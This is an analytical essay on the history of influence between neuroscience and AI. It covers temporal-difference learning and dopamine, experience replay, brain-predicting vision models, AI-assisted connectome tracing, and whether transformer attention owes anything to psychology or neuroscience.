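The brain evidence came from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, which recorded from single neurons in alert monkeys between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that earlier work had tied to reward. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get fruit juice. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice did not arrive, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

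This is the pattern in the first and last columns of the table, including the negative error for missing juice. In a later experiment, the neurons responded to juice again if it came half a second earlier or later than usual. Schultz and colleagues simulated the temporal-difference algorithm on a similar task and got the same shift. They proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast the error to the parts of the brain that make predictions and choose actions.

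Schultz's recordings came too late to be a source of the algorithm. His earliest relevant paper appeared in 1986, five years after the first Sutton-Barto model and three years after the pole-balancer. The 1997 paper came nine years after Sutton's formal theory, and according to that paper, data on animal behaviour originally inspired the algorithm. The idea passed from AI to neuroscience. According to the British Neuroscience Association, Peter Dayan was working at the Salk Institute when he realised that Schultz's data matched a signal already known in AI. Other scientists needed persuading. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013), Read Montague recalls seven rejections before a forerunner of the paper appeared in 1996.

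The match was incomplete. To keep track of time, the simulation gave each cue a separate signal for every moment after it appeared. Schultz and colleagues conceded that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this. The algorithm also implies that the error should shift gradually through the moments between cue and reward, as in the table's middle column, but early recordings did not clearly show this. Amo and colleagues reported such a shift in mice in 2022.

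In the same year, Jeong and colleagues challenged the whole prediction-error account in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They argued that animals look back from a reward to work out what caused it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, mice received drops of sugar water at random times. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the response to each drop should not grow as the mice get used to the drops, but it did. In 2025, Qian and colleagues, including Gershman, replied with experiments in which extra rewards weakened the link between a cue and its reward. They found that a temporal-difference model explained the dopamine signals better than the backward-looking model, as long as it realistically represented the time between trials. The prediction-error account remains the leading one, but its success depends on assumptions about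 what the animal keeps track of. The dispute matters little to AI developers, because temporal-difference learning works in software whether or not dopamine signals prediction errors.

### Experience replay

Hassabis et al make a stronger claim about experience replay, saying that theories of memory in the mammalian brain "directly inspired" it. A program with experience replay stores what happens to it and trains on the stored events again later. DeepMind used the technique in its deep Q-network, described in *Nature* in 2015, which learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen image and the score.

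Long-Ji Lin, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, had described experience replay under that name by 1992. He reasoned that a robot wastes information if it uses each experience only once, especially when the experience was rare or damaging, such as a collision. The neuroscience was developing at about the same time. In 1989 Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson reported that cells in the rat hippocampus that had been active while the animal was awake fired more during the sleep that followed. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton showed that cells that had fired together in a maze also tended to fire together in later sleep. Evidence that the cells repeat their original firing order came in 1996. The brain papers that Hassabis et al. cite for their claim date from 1995 onwards, too late to have inspired Lin.

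They could still have inspired DeepMind to use Lin's method, but the citations only weakly support that. DeepMind's first paper on the Atari program, in 2013, credited experience replay to Lin alone. The 2015 version called it biologically inspired and added references to research on the hippocampus. By then the authors included Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who had both studied the hippocampus as neuroscientists. They may have talked about replay with their colleagues long before anyone wrote it down. But another author, Martin Riedmiller, had trained neural networks on stored experience in 2005, so the team also had an engineering reason to try it.

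The technique was important. In DeepMind's tests, the program scored about 317 points at Breakout with replay and about 10 without it. Replay helped largely because the program drew its memories at random from a store of up to a million. Successive frames of a game are very similar, and a network that trains on them in order tends to overwrite what it has learned. The rat's hippocampus, by contrast, often replays events in sequence.

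The theory that Hassabis et al have in mind fits the program better than the recordings do. In 1995 James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores new events quickly and then replays them to the rest of the cortex, mixed in with older memories, so that new memories don't erase old ones. Hassabis et al acknowledge that the theory offered a solution to a known fault of artificial neural networks. The theory therefore came partly from AI.

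Hassabis et al also compare a later refinement with evidence that the hippocampus favours highly rewarding events. Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the refinement in 2015, giving priority to memories with large temporal-difference errors. The resemblance is loose, because an unexpected failure has as large an error as an equally unexpected success.

### Predicting a range of rewards

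In distributional reinforcement learning, the influence clearly ran from AI to neuroscience. Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts only the average future reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind proposed learning the probability of each possible future reward, and their program beat earlier ones on the Atari games.

A program can learn about the spread of rewards, as well as their average, by training many predictors that respond differently to rewards above and below their predictions. Suppose that a reward is either 0 or 10, with equal chances. A predictor that responds equally to positive and negative errors settles at 5. One that learns three times as fast from positive errors settles at the prediction V where 3 × (10 − V) = V, which gives V = 7.5. One with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. The differences between these predictions reflect how spread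 out the rewards are.

If dopamine neurons work like this, the same reward should produce a positive error in some and a negative error in others. A reward of 5, for example, would be a negative error for the optimistic predictor and a positive one for the pessimistic predictor. Dabney and colleagues tested this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), using recordings that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had made in mice. The mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. The neurons differed in how much liquid it took to change their response from a decrease to an increase, and those that needed more also responded more strongly to positive errors than to negative ones. The researchers could reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses.

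Members of Uchida's laboratory had published a paper in 2016 emphasising how similar dopamine neurons' responses were. The differences between cells became interesting once an algorithm gave them a possible purpose, which fits Gershman's point that theory has to come first. The finding came too late to inspire the 2017 algorithm, and AI researchers already had a reason to develop it further because it scored higher on Atari games.

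## How has AI changed neuroscience?

AI has given neuroscientists their most accurate models of how the brain responds to pictures and speech, and much of the software that maps its wiring. The models were something of a by-product, since engineers had trained networks to recognise objects before neuroscientists found that the activity inside those networks predicted the activity of neurons. As with dopamine and temporal-difference learning, the algorithm came before the evidence from brains. The mapping software matters more to anyone thinking of funding brain emulation, because it makes the cost of brain research depend on progress in AI.

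### Networks that predict neurons

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues reported an experiment that became a model for this work. They showed macaques 5,760 images of objects against unrelated backgrounds and recorded from two areas of the visual system, V4 and IT. IT lies further along the visual pathway, and many of its neurons respond to whole objects, such as faces. The researchers also trained a convolutional network to categorise objects, without using brain data.

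To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both of them the same images. Each image produces a set of activities in one layer of the network, x₁ to xₙ, and a response at each electrode. For one electrode, the researchers choose the weights and the constant b so that

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

comes as close as possible to the real response on most of the images. They then test the formula on images they held back. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* applies this method layer by layer. Early layers of a network predicted V4 better than late layers did, and late layers predicted IT better, although nobody had trained the network to follow the order of the brain's areas.

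After excluding random noise, the last layer of the 2014 network predicted about half of the variation in IT responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. Among the many candidate networks the team compared, those that categorised objects better also tended to predict IT responses better. This suggested that networks and brains that solve the same problem come to encode images in similar ways.

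Later work found a limit to this trend. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) tested more than 600 vision networks on eight sets of brain recordings. Three sets came from electrodes in macaques. Five came from people, through functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, or through sensors outside the head that detect electrical or magnetic signals.

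Their measure of fit is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for noise. A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so even a perfect model could not predict every response. If noise limits a perfect model to a correlation of 0.5 and a network reaches 0.4, the network scores 0.8. With the simple formula above, the scores were 0.80 on the largest macaque dataset, 0.69 on one fMRI dataset and 0.25 on the noisiest recordings from scalp electrodes. Squaring a score gives roughly the share of predictable variation the network explains, so even a score of 0.80 leaves about a third unexplained.

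The researchers fitted their results with a curve:

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α).

S is the score and X is the number of training images, the size of the network or the amount of computation. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. As X grows, the term after the minus sign shrinks towards zero, so the score levels off at E. The score levelled off for every kind of recording, and adding images helped more than enlarging the network.

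Two of their other results bear on whether copying the brain improves AI. CORnet-S, a network whose design borrows from the visual cortex, resembled the brain well after very little training, while vision transformers lagged behind but could overtake it with more training. Biological structure seems to have made up for scarce data, much as it did for the early convolutional networks. The team also trained one transformer further on brain recordings, which raised its average brain-similarity score from 0.529 to 0.535 but lowered its accuracy at recognising objects from 78.3% to 76.9%. The changes are small, but four other networks showed the same trade-off, so making a network's activity more brain-like does not necessarily make it more useful.

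A more capable network does not necessarily work more like a brain. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) compared networks with primates on both behaviour and brain activity. As the networks grew and were trained on more images, their behaviour kept getting closer to that of primates, but the match between their internal activity and that of primate neurons stopped improving.

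### Models trained on brain recordings

Neuroscientists have also begun to train large networks directly on brain recordings. They call these foundation models, a term for large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's version, TRIBE v2. In TRIBE v2, existing AI models turn the pictures, sounds and words of a film into numbers. Another network, trained on about 450 hours of fMRI from 25 people, uses those numbers to predict the pattern of brain activity.

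The team then tested TRIBE v2 on 695 other people. On the dataset with the clearest recordings, its predictions correlated at about 0.4 with the group's average response, twice the figure for the median person's own scan. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because a single person's scan contains noise that a prediction doesn't.

TRIBE v2 also reproduced the results of some classic experiments. When the researchers gave it images of faces, places, bodies and written characters, it predicted extra activity in the regions that earlier studies had linked to each. A neuroscientist could therefore try out an experiment on it before paying for scanner time. Its accuracy was still rising when the researchers ran out of scans to train it on, so more brain data may keep improving such models even where more ordinary images no longer help.

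Stanford University plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (Mesa, 2026), an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. That is about 140 hours per person, and more than twelve times the total that Meta used for training and testing. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

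A "digital twin" in this sense is much less than an emulation. The Stanford model will learn from fMRI and magnetic recordings, which blur together the activity of huge numbers of neurons. TRIBE v2 has the same limitation, and it models a brain that watches and listens but never acts. Recordings from animals can show single cells. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* reports that Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford trained a model of the mouse visual cortex on activity they recorded while mice watched action movies, and that the model can predict how neurons will respond to new videos. But the model covers only one part of the brain, and it doesn't need to form memories or control a body to predict those responses.

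### Why prediction is not explanation

Neuroscientists disagree about how much they will learn from these models. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that models will keep improving as they train on more brain data. The article also reports a November 2026 debate in *The Journal of Neuroscience* between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body.

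We can predict what a system does without knowing what causes it. For example, a table of sunset times predicts when a town's streetlights come on equally well whether a timer or a light sensor controls them. To find out which, someone has to intervene, such as by covering the sensor at noon to see whether the lights come on.

Brain models have the same problem. Gokce and colleagues found that models with different designs reach similar scores with enough training. Convolutional networks and transformers combine the parts of an image differently, so they can't both faithfully copy the brain's method. We can't tell from their scores which is closer to that method, or whether either is close.

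Language models are another example. Some have learned only from text, yet their internal activity helps predict how a person's auditory cortex responds to speech. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* argues that a good score rarely shows why a model resembles the brain, and recommends finding the relevant mechanism inside the model and disturbing it to see what changes, the equivalent of covering the light sensor. This is easier in a model than in a living brain because researchers can alter any part of the model and repeat the same test.

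The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that these models can learn from several animals and then predict neural activity in another, which suggests that brains share patterns of activity that a machine can learn. Researchers have used activity alone to predict fairly well which visual area a mouse neuron belongs to, and to distinguish as many as 11 types of excitatory cell. But the essay cautions that a model with a vast number of parameters may never yield rules as short and understandable as Newton's laws. It also cautions that modelling a brain without a body may take more data than anyone can collect, because the signals that reach any brain area depend on attention, the state of the body and perhaps a lifetime of experience.

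If the aim is to understand the brain, the doubts seem stronger at present, but a model can be useful even if nobody understands how it works. The same essay suggests that doctors might use a model to choose which neurons to stimulate in a patient. AI developers have less to gain from such a model, because it doesn't give them a principle to program. TRIBE v2 is also built on existing AI models, so AI developers already have many of the features it uses to predict brain activity.

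### How software traces a connectome

AI's contribution to brain mapping is more concrete. When biologists mapped the first connectome, that of *C. elegans*, they traced neurons with felt-tip pens on printed images, according to Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*. The work took about a decade. Today the process usually runs as follows:

1. Researchers preserve and stain the brain, then cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick.
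2. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) notes that Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome.
3. Software lines up the images to form a three-dimensional block.
4. A neural network, usually a convolutional one, estimates which neighbouring points belong to the same cell, and software joins those points into neurons.
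5. Other networks find the synapses and estimate which chemical each neuron releases.
6. People look for mistakes and correct them, which is called proofreading.

In step 4, neuroscientists map brains with a software design that itself owes something to recordings from cats' brains. The software replaces most, but not all, of the work with felt-tip pens. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two together, and even a small error rate adds up over a long fibre. If the software follows a fibre correctly from one slice to the next 99.9% of the time, its chance of making no mistake over 1,000 slices is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 40 nanometres each, those slices span only 0.04 millimetres. Raising the accuracy to 99.99% raises the chance to about 90%, but over 10,000 slices it falls back to about 37%.

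Human correction therefore remains a large part of the work. Scientists and experienced proofreaders have been correcting the AI tracing in FlyWire, the project that mapped the brain of an adult female fruit fly, since 2019. According to the project's main paper, from 2024, proofreading 139,255 neurons took about 33 person-years, which is a little under half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. In a millimetre-scale sample of human cortex, experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron. Human neurons are larger and more branched than a fly's, so the difference doesn't measure progress in the software.

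Progress is clearer over a longer period. Kyllmann and Keesey point out that the fly connectome also took about a decade but has 400 times as many neurons as the worm's and 7,000 times as many synapses. They credit advances in both microscopy and AI. The fly project also had many more people, so AI deserves only part of the credit. Still, nobody could have traced the fly's brain by hand in that time. A second team has since completed a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, presented in Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*.

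These maps have already led to discoveries. Kyllmann and Keesey describe the Dm3 neurons in the fly's visual system, whose fibres had seemed randomly scattered. The connectome showed that they come in three subtypes, each running along a different axis of the eye. From this wiring alone, researchers predicted a circuit for seeing shapes, and recordings from living flies later supported the prediction. The connectome suggested a mechanism that experiments could test, which a foundation model's high score doesn't do by itself. However, the number of synapses between two neurons doesn't directly give the strength of their connection.

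Mapping larger brains will require far better software. Kyllmann and Keesey estimate that a mouse brain has about 700 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human brain up to 850,000 times as many. If each neuron took as long to correct as a fly's, proofreading would take about 23,000 person-years for a mouse brain and about 28 million for a human brain. No plausible grant could pay for that much work, so mapping a whole human brain is feasible only if AI takes over almost all of the correction.

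### How far AI has spread through neuroscience

AI is important to brain mapping, but most neuroscientists may not use it. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) examined about 856,000 papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2019, and found that 3% had an AI-related term in the title or abstract. The yearly share grew quickly from 2007 and reached 10% at the end of the period.

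The researchers who wrote these papers formed a fairly separate group. Those with a background in mathematics, computing or engineering wrote more AI papers per person than those with a biomedical background. AI users became more isolated within the network of co-authors, and journals that published a lot of AI work drew on researchers who already worked in AI. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) grouped a nearly identical set of papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. It found that AI had grown alongside research on neurodegenerative diseases in particular, and that AI methods developed in one subfield rarely spread to another.

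The counts are rough. The list of neuroscience journals includes *Neurocomputing*, which one of the two databases behind the list classifies only as computer science, so some of the apparent isolation may come from counting computer scientists as neuroscientists. But the method also misses conference papers and any paper that relied on AI to process its images without mentioning this in the title or abstract. The data end before the fly connectome and the recent foundation models. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, says that neuroscience has gained better atlases, tools and models thanks to advances in AI.

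Both citation studies measure how far AI has spread into neuroscience, not how much AI developers learn from neuroscience. A funder therefore can't use the 3% or 10% figure to estimate how much brain research speeds up AI.

### Faster AI makes brain mapping cheaper

Emulation's dependence on AI complicates any plan to have emulation arrive first. Suppose a mapping project costs $100 million: $10 million for slicing and imaging and $90 million for proofreading. If better AI cuts the cost of proofreading tenfold, the whole project costs $19 million. If AI removes the need for proofreading entirely, the project costs $10 million, and any further savings have to come from slicing and imaging.

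A surge in AI would also speed up brain mapping, though not necessarily by as much, because better software doesn't automatically speed up the slicing of brains. Slowing AI down would tend to delay the maps. The delay might be modest if the slowdown covered only the largest general-purpose models, since the networks that trace neurons are small and specialised, and researchers could keep improving them. But a broad slowdown would hold back the automation that a human connectome needs.

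Von Neumann's claim that the sciences are too intertwined for anyone to hold back one branch is therefore partly right. Changing the speed of AI also changes the speed of brain mapping, but a funder can still influence the gap between them. Funding microscopes and sample preparation supports steps that better software won't speed up by itself, while funding tracing software may buy improvements that general progress in AI would soon have brought anyway.

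## How much does today's AI owe to neuroscience?

Today's leading AI systems owe the neural network itself to neuroscience, but little of what researchers have added to it since 1990. Most AI investment now goes into one design, the transformer, which relies on an operation called attention. Despite the psychological name, the history of attention gives little support to the idea that it came from research on minds or brains. If it did, those fields could claim credit for the most important AI method of the past decade.

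### From machine translation to the transformer

In 2014, neural translation programs used recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and feed part of their own output back in as input. The network had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before writing the first word of the translation, so it translated long sentences poorly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the program look back at every word of the original sentence each time it chose a new word.

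Their program scores how relevant each original word is to the word it is about to write. It then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

Finally, it uses these weights to average the lists of numbers that stand for the original words. Suppose the program is translating "the red car" into French and is about to write "voiture". If the scores are 0 for "the", 1 for "red" and 3 for "car", the weights are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the average mostly reflects "car". Backpropagation adjusts the scoring along with the rest of the network, without anyone specifying which words correspond.

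In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, dropped the recurrent network and kept the attention. In their transformer, the words of a text attend to one another. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. The score of word j for word i is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where qᵢ is the query of word i, kⱼ is the key of word j and d is the length of each list. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. In "The nurse closed the window because it was rattling", a trained network might score "window" highly for "it", and so mix the value of "window" into its representation of "it".

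The transformer's main advantage was speed. A recurrent network has to process a text one word at a time, while a transformer can process all the words at once during training, which suits graphics chips. The team trained its largest translation model in three and a half days on eight of these chips.

### Does attention come from psychology?

Huckins, in *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI*, an article about a 2024 symposium at Stanford, accepts that transformers don't obviously resemble networks in the brain but traces their ancestry to attention research in psychology. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, trace attention to the cortex, which has to allocate its processing selectively to the inputs that matter. (NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience to improve AI, or AI to model the brain.)

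The timing makes such an influence possible. In 1953 the psychologist Colin Cherry reported that people who repeat aloud speech played into one ear notice very little of what is played into the other, and psychologists have studied selective attention ever since.

Neither the 2014 paper nor the 2017 paper cites any psychology or neuroscience. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau recalled that the idea for attention came from translation exercises at school, in which a pupil's gaze moves back and forth between the two texts. Bengio supplied the word "attention" late in the writing of the 2014 paper. So the inspiration was an everyday observation about translating, and it required no laboratory result.

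Another line of AI research did draw on studies of vision. In 2014 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind built a network that processed an image through a series of small glimpses, and they cited research on how people look at scenes. Hassabis et al. discuss this work and also suggest that studies of how people direct attention to their memories inspired AI. They count the 2014 translation program among the successes, but its inventors didn't mention such studies.

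The glimpsing network also kept more of the psychology of attention. It saved work by processing one part of the image and ignoring the rest. Psychologists usually explain human attention by the same need to save work. A transformer scores every pair of words, including the pairs that turn out not to matter. For a text of 1,000 words, that makes a million scores each time it does this, or about half as many if words can attend only to earlier ones. The principle that Zador and colleagues cite therefore fits the glimpsing network better than the transformer.

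The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* identifies two more differences. Human attention depends on what a person expects and chooses to do, while a transformer's attention measures how strongly words relate to each other. Also, most layers of a neural network multiply activities by stored weights, roughly as synapses do, but attention multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be hard for neurons to do. Zador and colleagues partly answer the second point by suggesting that short-lived changes in synapses could hold recent context much as a transformer does. Even if they are right, that wouldn't show that anyone got the idea for transformer attention from the brain.

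Other people had reached most of the method without drawing on neuroscience. In 1964 the statisticians Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson separately proposed predicting a value by averaging known values, with more weight on the more similar cases. By about 1990, translation researchers at IBM were estimating which words correspond to which. Seven weeks after the translation paper, Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind described a network that looks things up in a memory by comparing a key with every entry and averaging the results, which is nearly the same operation. They did discuss the psychology and neuroscience of working memory. So researchers interested in the brain might well have developed attention if the translation researchers hadn't, but the two papers came so close together that neither team can have saved the field much time.

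A developer who insisted on copying the brain in 2017 would have stayed with recurrent networks, which were slower than the transformer. Recurrent networks were inspired by the brain's many recurrent connections and seemed the way forward a decade ago, according to The Transmitter's essay. Some developers are now returning to similar designs, partly to save energy, but according to the essay, these don't necessarily have parallels in the brain either.

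### Residual connections, scaling laws and human feedback

Transformers also depend on residual connections, which Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2015 for recognising images. They had found that adding layers to an ordinary deep network could make it worse, even on the images it had trained on. So they had each block of layers compute a correction F(x) to its input x and pass on x + F(x). A block with nothing useful to add can then learn F(x) = 0 and pass its input on unchanged. They compared the idea with methods for solving equations and compressing images, and cited no neuroscience. In 2016 Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio argued that such networks resemble the visual cortex, but engineers were already using them.

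Scaling laws describe how a model improves as it gets larger. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls roughly in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling of N reduces the error by about 5%. They found this by training many models and fitting curves to the results, and the formula contains nothing about brains.

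Training on human feedback has a slightly better claim to a link with the study of minds. People compare two answers from a model, and a second network learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The formula comes from a 1952 paper by statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to produce answers with high scores. Experiments on animals influenced reinforcement learning, but they were mostly psychology and hardly any neuroscience.

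### Counting twenty innovations

A 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong includes a tally of major deep learning innovations. It rates neuroscience's influence as strong if neuroscience was a direct cause, and as weak if there is a connection but the innovation would plausibly have happened without it.

| Influence | Innovations |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | The concept of a neural network (1958); convolutional networks (1989) |
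| Weak (5) | Temporal-difference learning (1988); recurrent networks (1990); experience replay (1992); rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input (2011); attention (2014) |
| None (13) | Backpropagation (1986); LSTMs, recurrent networks with a longer memory (1997); dropout, which switches off random units during training (2012); word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words (2013); generative adversarial networks, which learn by competing (2014); Adam, a method of adjusting weights (2014); batch normalisation, which keeps activities in a workable range (2015); residual connections (2015); transformers (2017); mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each word (2017); scaling laws (2020); diffusion models, which make images by removing noise (2020); human feedback (2022) |

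The list has no stated selection rule, and it comes from an appendix that the essay's author says was written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude. The author thinks emulation research is a poor investment, but had no obvious reason to play down neuroscience's influence, because a small influence makes emulation research look less dangerous, which weakens the case against it.

Some ratings are open to dispute. "None" seems fair for dropout, because when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012, they compared it with sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that have come to depend on one another. But The Transmitter's essay counts dropout as inspired by neuroscience, because real synapses sometimes fail to transmit, and Hassabis et al attribute it to the randomness of neurons' firing. "Weak" seems right for rectified units. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio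 argued that these units model real neurons better than the alternatives do, but Vinod Nair and Hinton had already derived the same unit mathematically in 2010.

Six of the eight innovations from before 2012 have at least a weak connection to neuroscience, compared with one of the twelve since. Part of this contrast may arise because the list divides recent work more finely. Adam and batch normalisation, both aids to training, each count as one innovation, as does the neural network. If the list split the neural network into four ideas, such as simple units, weighted connections, memory stored in those connections and learning by changing them, the strong group would grow from two out of twenty to five out of twenty-three.

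The result shifts the other way if we count only the innovations that today's large language models use. A typical model uses about ten of the twenty: neural networks, attention, backpropagation, word embeddings, Adam or a similar optimizer, residual connections, the transformer design, mixture of experts, scaling laws and human feedback. Of these, only neural networks have a strong connection to neuroscience, and only attention has a weak one. Two other innovations with weak connections partly qualify for this shorter list, because some training on human feedback uses temporal-difference errors and many models use smoother relatives of rectified units.

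The tally looks very different if the neural network counts as the foundation of the rest. Roughly fifteen of the other nineteen innovations are ways of building or training neural networks, and would have little use without them. Huckins takes this view in saying that ChatGPT wouldn't exist without neuroscience. But the same reasoning would also credit neuroscience with the modern computer, since The Transmitter's essay points out that von Neumann's 1945 report on its design cited only one work, the paper by McCulloch and Pitts. Spreadsheets would then owe their existence to neuroscience too, which few people would accept. Language models also need calculus, computer chips and an enormous amount of text, and this reasoning would give each of them full credit for the achievement.

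A funder deciding on a new grant should give little weight to the neural network as a past contribution, because the idea has been public since 1943 and further brain research cannot supply it again. Recent innovations are a better guide to what further brain research might contribute, but they don't prove that neuroscience has nothing large left to offer. The two strong entries are 31 years apart. If such contributions arrive at random, once every 31 years on average, the chance of none in the 33 years from 1989 to 2022 is e^(−33/31), or about 34%, so a gap of that length is weak evidence that they have stopped.

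### The dispute over credit

In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called neuroscience an "important driver" of progress in AI, and in the journal version a year later they called it "essential". Their opinion carries weight because the 27 authors include Bengio, who helped invent attention, and Yann LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks. But the claim also helps their case for funding, since in the next sentence of the abstract they call for investment in NeuroAI to speed up AI.

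The 2026 paper by Zador and colleagues grew out of an August 2025 workshop that the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, held for about seventy researchers and programme managers. Zador and colleagues also request funding, including for fellowships, shared hardware and joint projects between laboratories. This doesn't make the paper's history wrong, but a funder should check it before relying on it.

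Some of the history that Zador and colleagues give is wrong. They say that the major leaps in AI each came from a specific finding in neuroscience, yet one of their examples is temporal-difference learning, which they acknowledge Sutton and Barto developed independently of the dopamine recordings. They also say that perceptrons, convolutional networks and transformers all began in academic research, and that industry only scaled them up. But convolutional networks came from Fukushima, who worked for a broadcaster, and LeCun's team, who worked for a telephone company, and most of the transformer's inventors worked for Google. Their argument that studying brains could help AI with its present weaknesses doesn't depend on this history and may still be right.

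Hassabis et al. argue that neuroscience can inspire new algorithms. They say it can also validate existing ones, because an algorithm that brains also use is more likely to belong in a general intelligence. Their paper came out in July 2017, a few weeks after the transformer paper. They expected ideas from the brain to guide AI research, and the transformer's success since then is evidence against that.

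Gershman concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. He has less reason than most to play down the connection, since a research centre devoted to brains, minds and machines funded his work. His conclusion fits the record since the 1980s well, but fits the origin of neural networks less well. He chose not to examine that origin closely because he considered convolutional networks and reinforcement learning better tests of what neuroscience specifically contributed.

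Gershman recommends looking for convergence between AI methods and the brain rather than for inspiration, which is close to what Hassabis et al. call validation. He stresses that a match with the brain is neither necessary nor sufficient for an algorithm to be good, and that developers shouldn't reduce the brain to a single score and train for it. His example is the randomness in neural activity, which neuroscientists have proposed helps the brain explore its options or weigh probabilities. Both proposals borrow from engineering.

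Recent evidence suggests that resemblance to the brain is a weak guide to which AI designs work best. When Gokce and colleagues trained a vision network further on brain recordings, it became slightly more brain-like but slightly worse at recognising objects. Choosing designs by their resemblance to the brain would also have favoured recurrent networks over transformers in 2017. Signs of convergence between transformers and the brain came later, when developers were already using transformers. In 2022 James Whittington and colleagues showed that a transformer with a modified way of tracking position develops units resembling the cells rats use to keep track of their location.

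Dan Yamins, who led the 2014 experiment comparing a vision network with the brains of macaques, has no doubt that neuroscience influenced the building of neural networks, Huckins reports. But he argues that AI systems don't have to follow the latest findings in neuroscience, since they can work well without resembling a brain. He takes this position even though his own field would gain if AI did need those findings. He values brain research for its own sake and for treating disease.

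In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), the neuroscientist Renato Duarte similarly concludes from citations that the connection between the fields is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly borrow tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers borrow from neuroscience is classical concepts. He thinks AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in how they work.

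The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page lists two replies to Duarte. One argues that the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers shows substantial influence, and that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. But AI and the brain may have arrived at similar designs independently, and the number of papers doesn't show how many changed the systems people use. The other reply makes the stronger objection that citations may miss influence that passed through people.

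### People who moved between the fields

The conference now called NeurIPS, where Vaswani and colleagues presented the transformer, began in 1987 as a meeting on neural information processing systems "natural and synthetic". Its early meetings brought together engineers and people who modelled real nervous systems. LeCun's team presented its zip code reader there in 1989. Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist who invented an early learning network with Hinton and David Ackley, has led the foundation behind the conference since the 1990s. He also co-wrote both NeuroAI papers. Machine learning came to dominate the conference as it grew, and many computational neuroscientists now meet elsewhere.

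DeepMind has similar roots. Hassabis had a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience when he co-founded the company in 2010, and he met another founder, Shane Legg, at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Hinton, who studied experimental psychology as an undergraduate, set up that unit in 1998. DeepMind kept hiring neuroscientists. Brain Inspired's *BI 193 Kim Stachenfeld*, a podcast interview with one of them, introduces DeepMind as an AI company that grew out of neuroscience principles.

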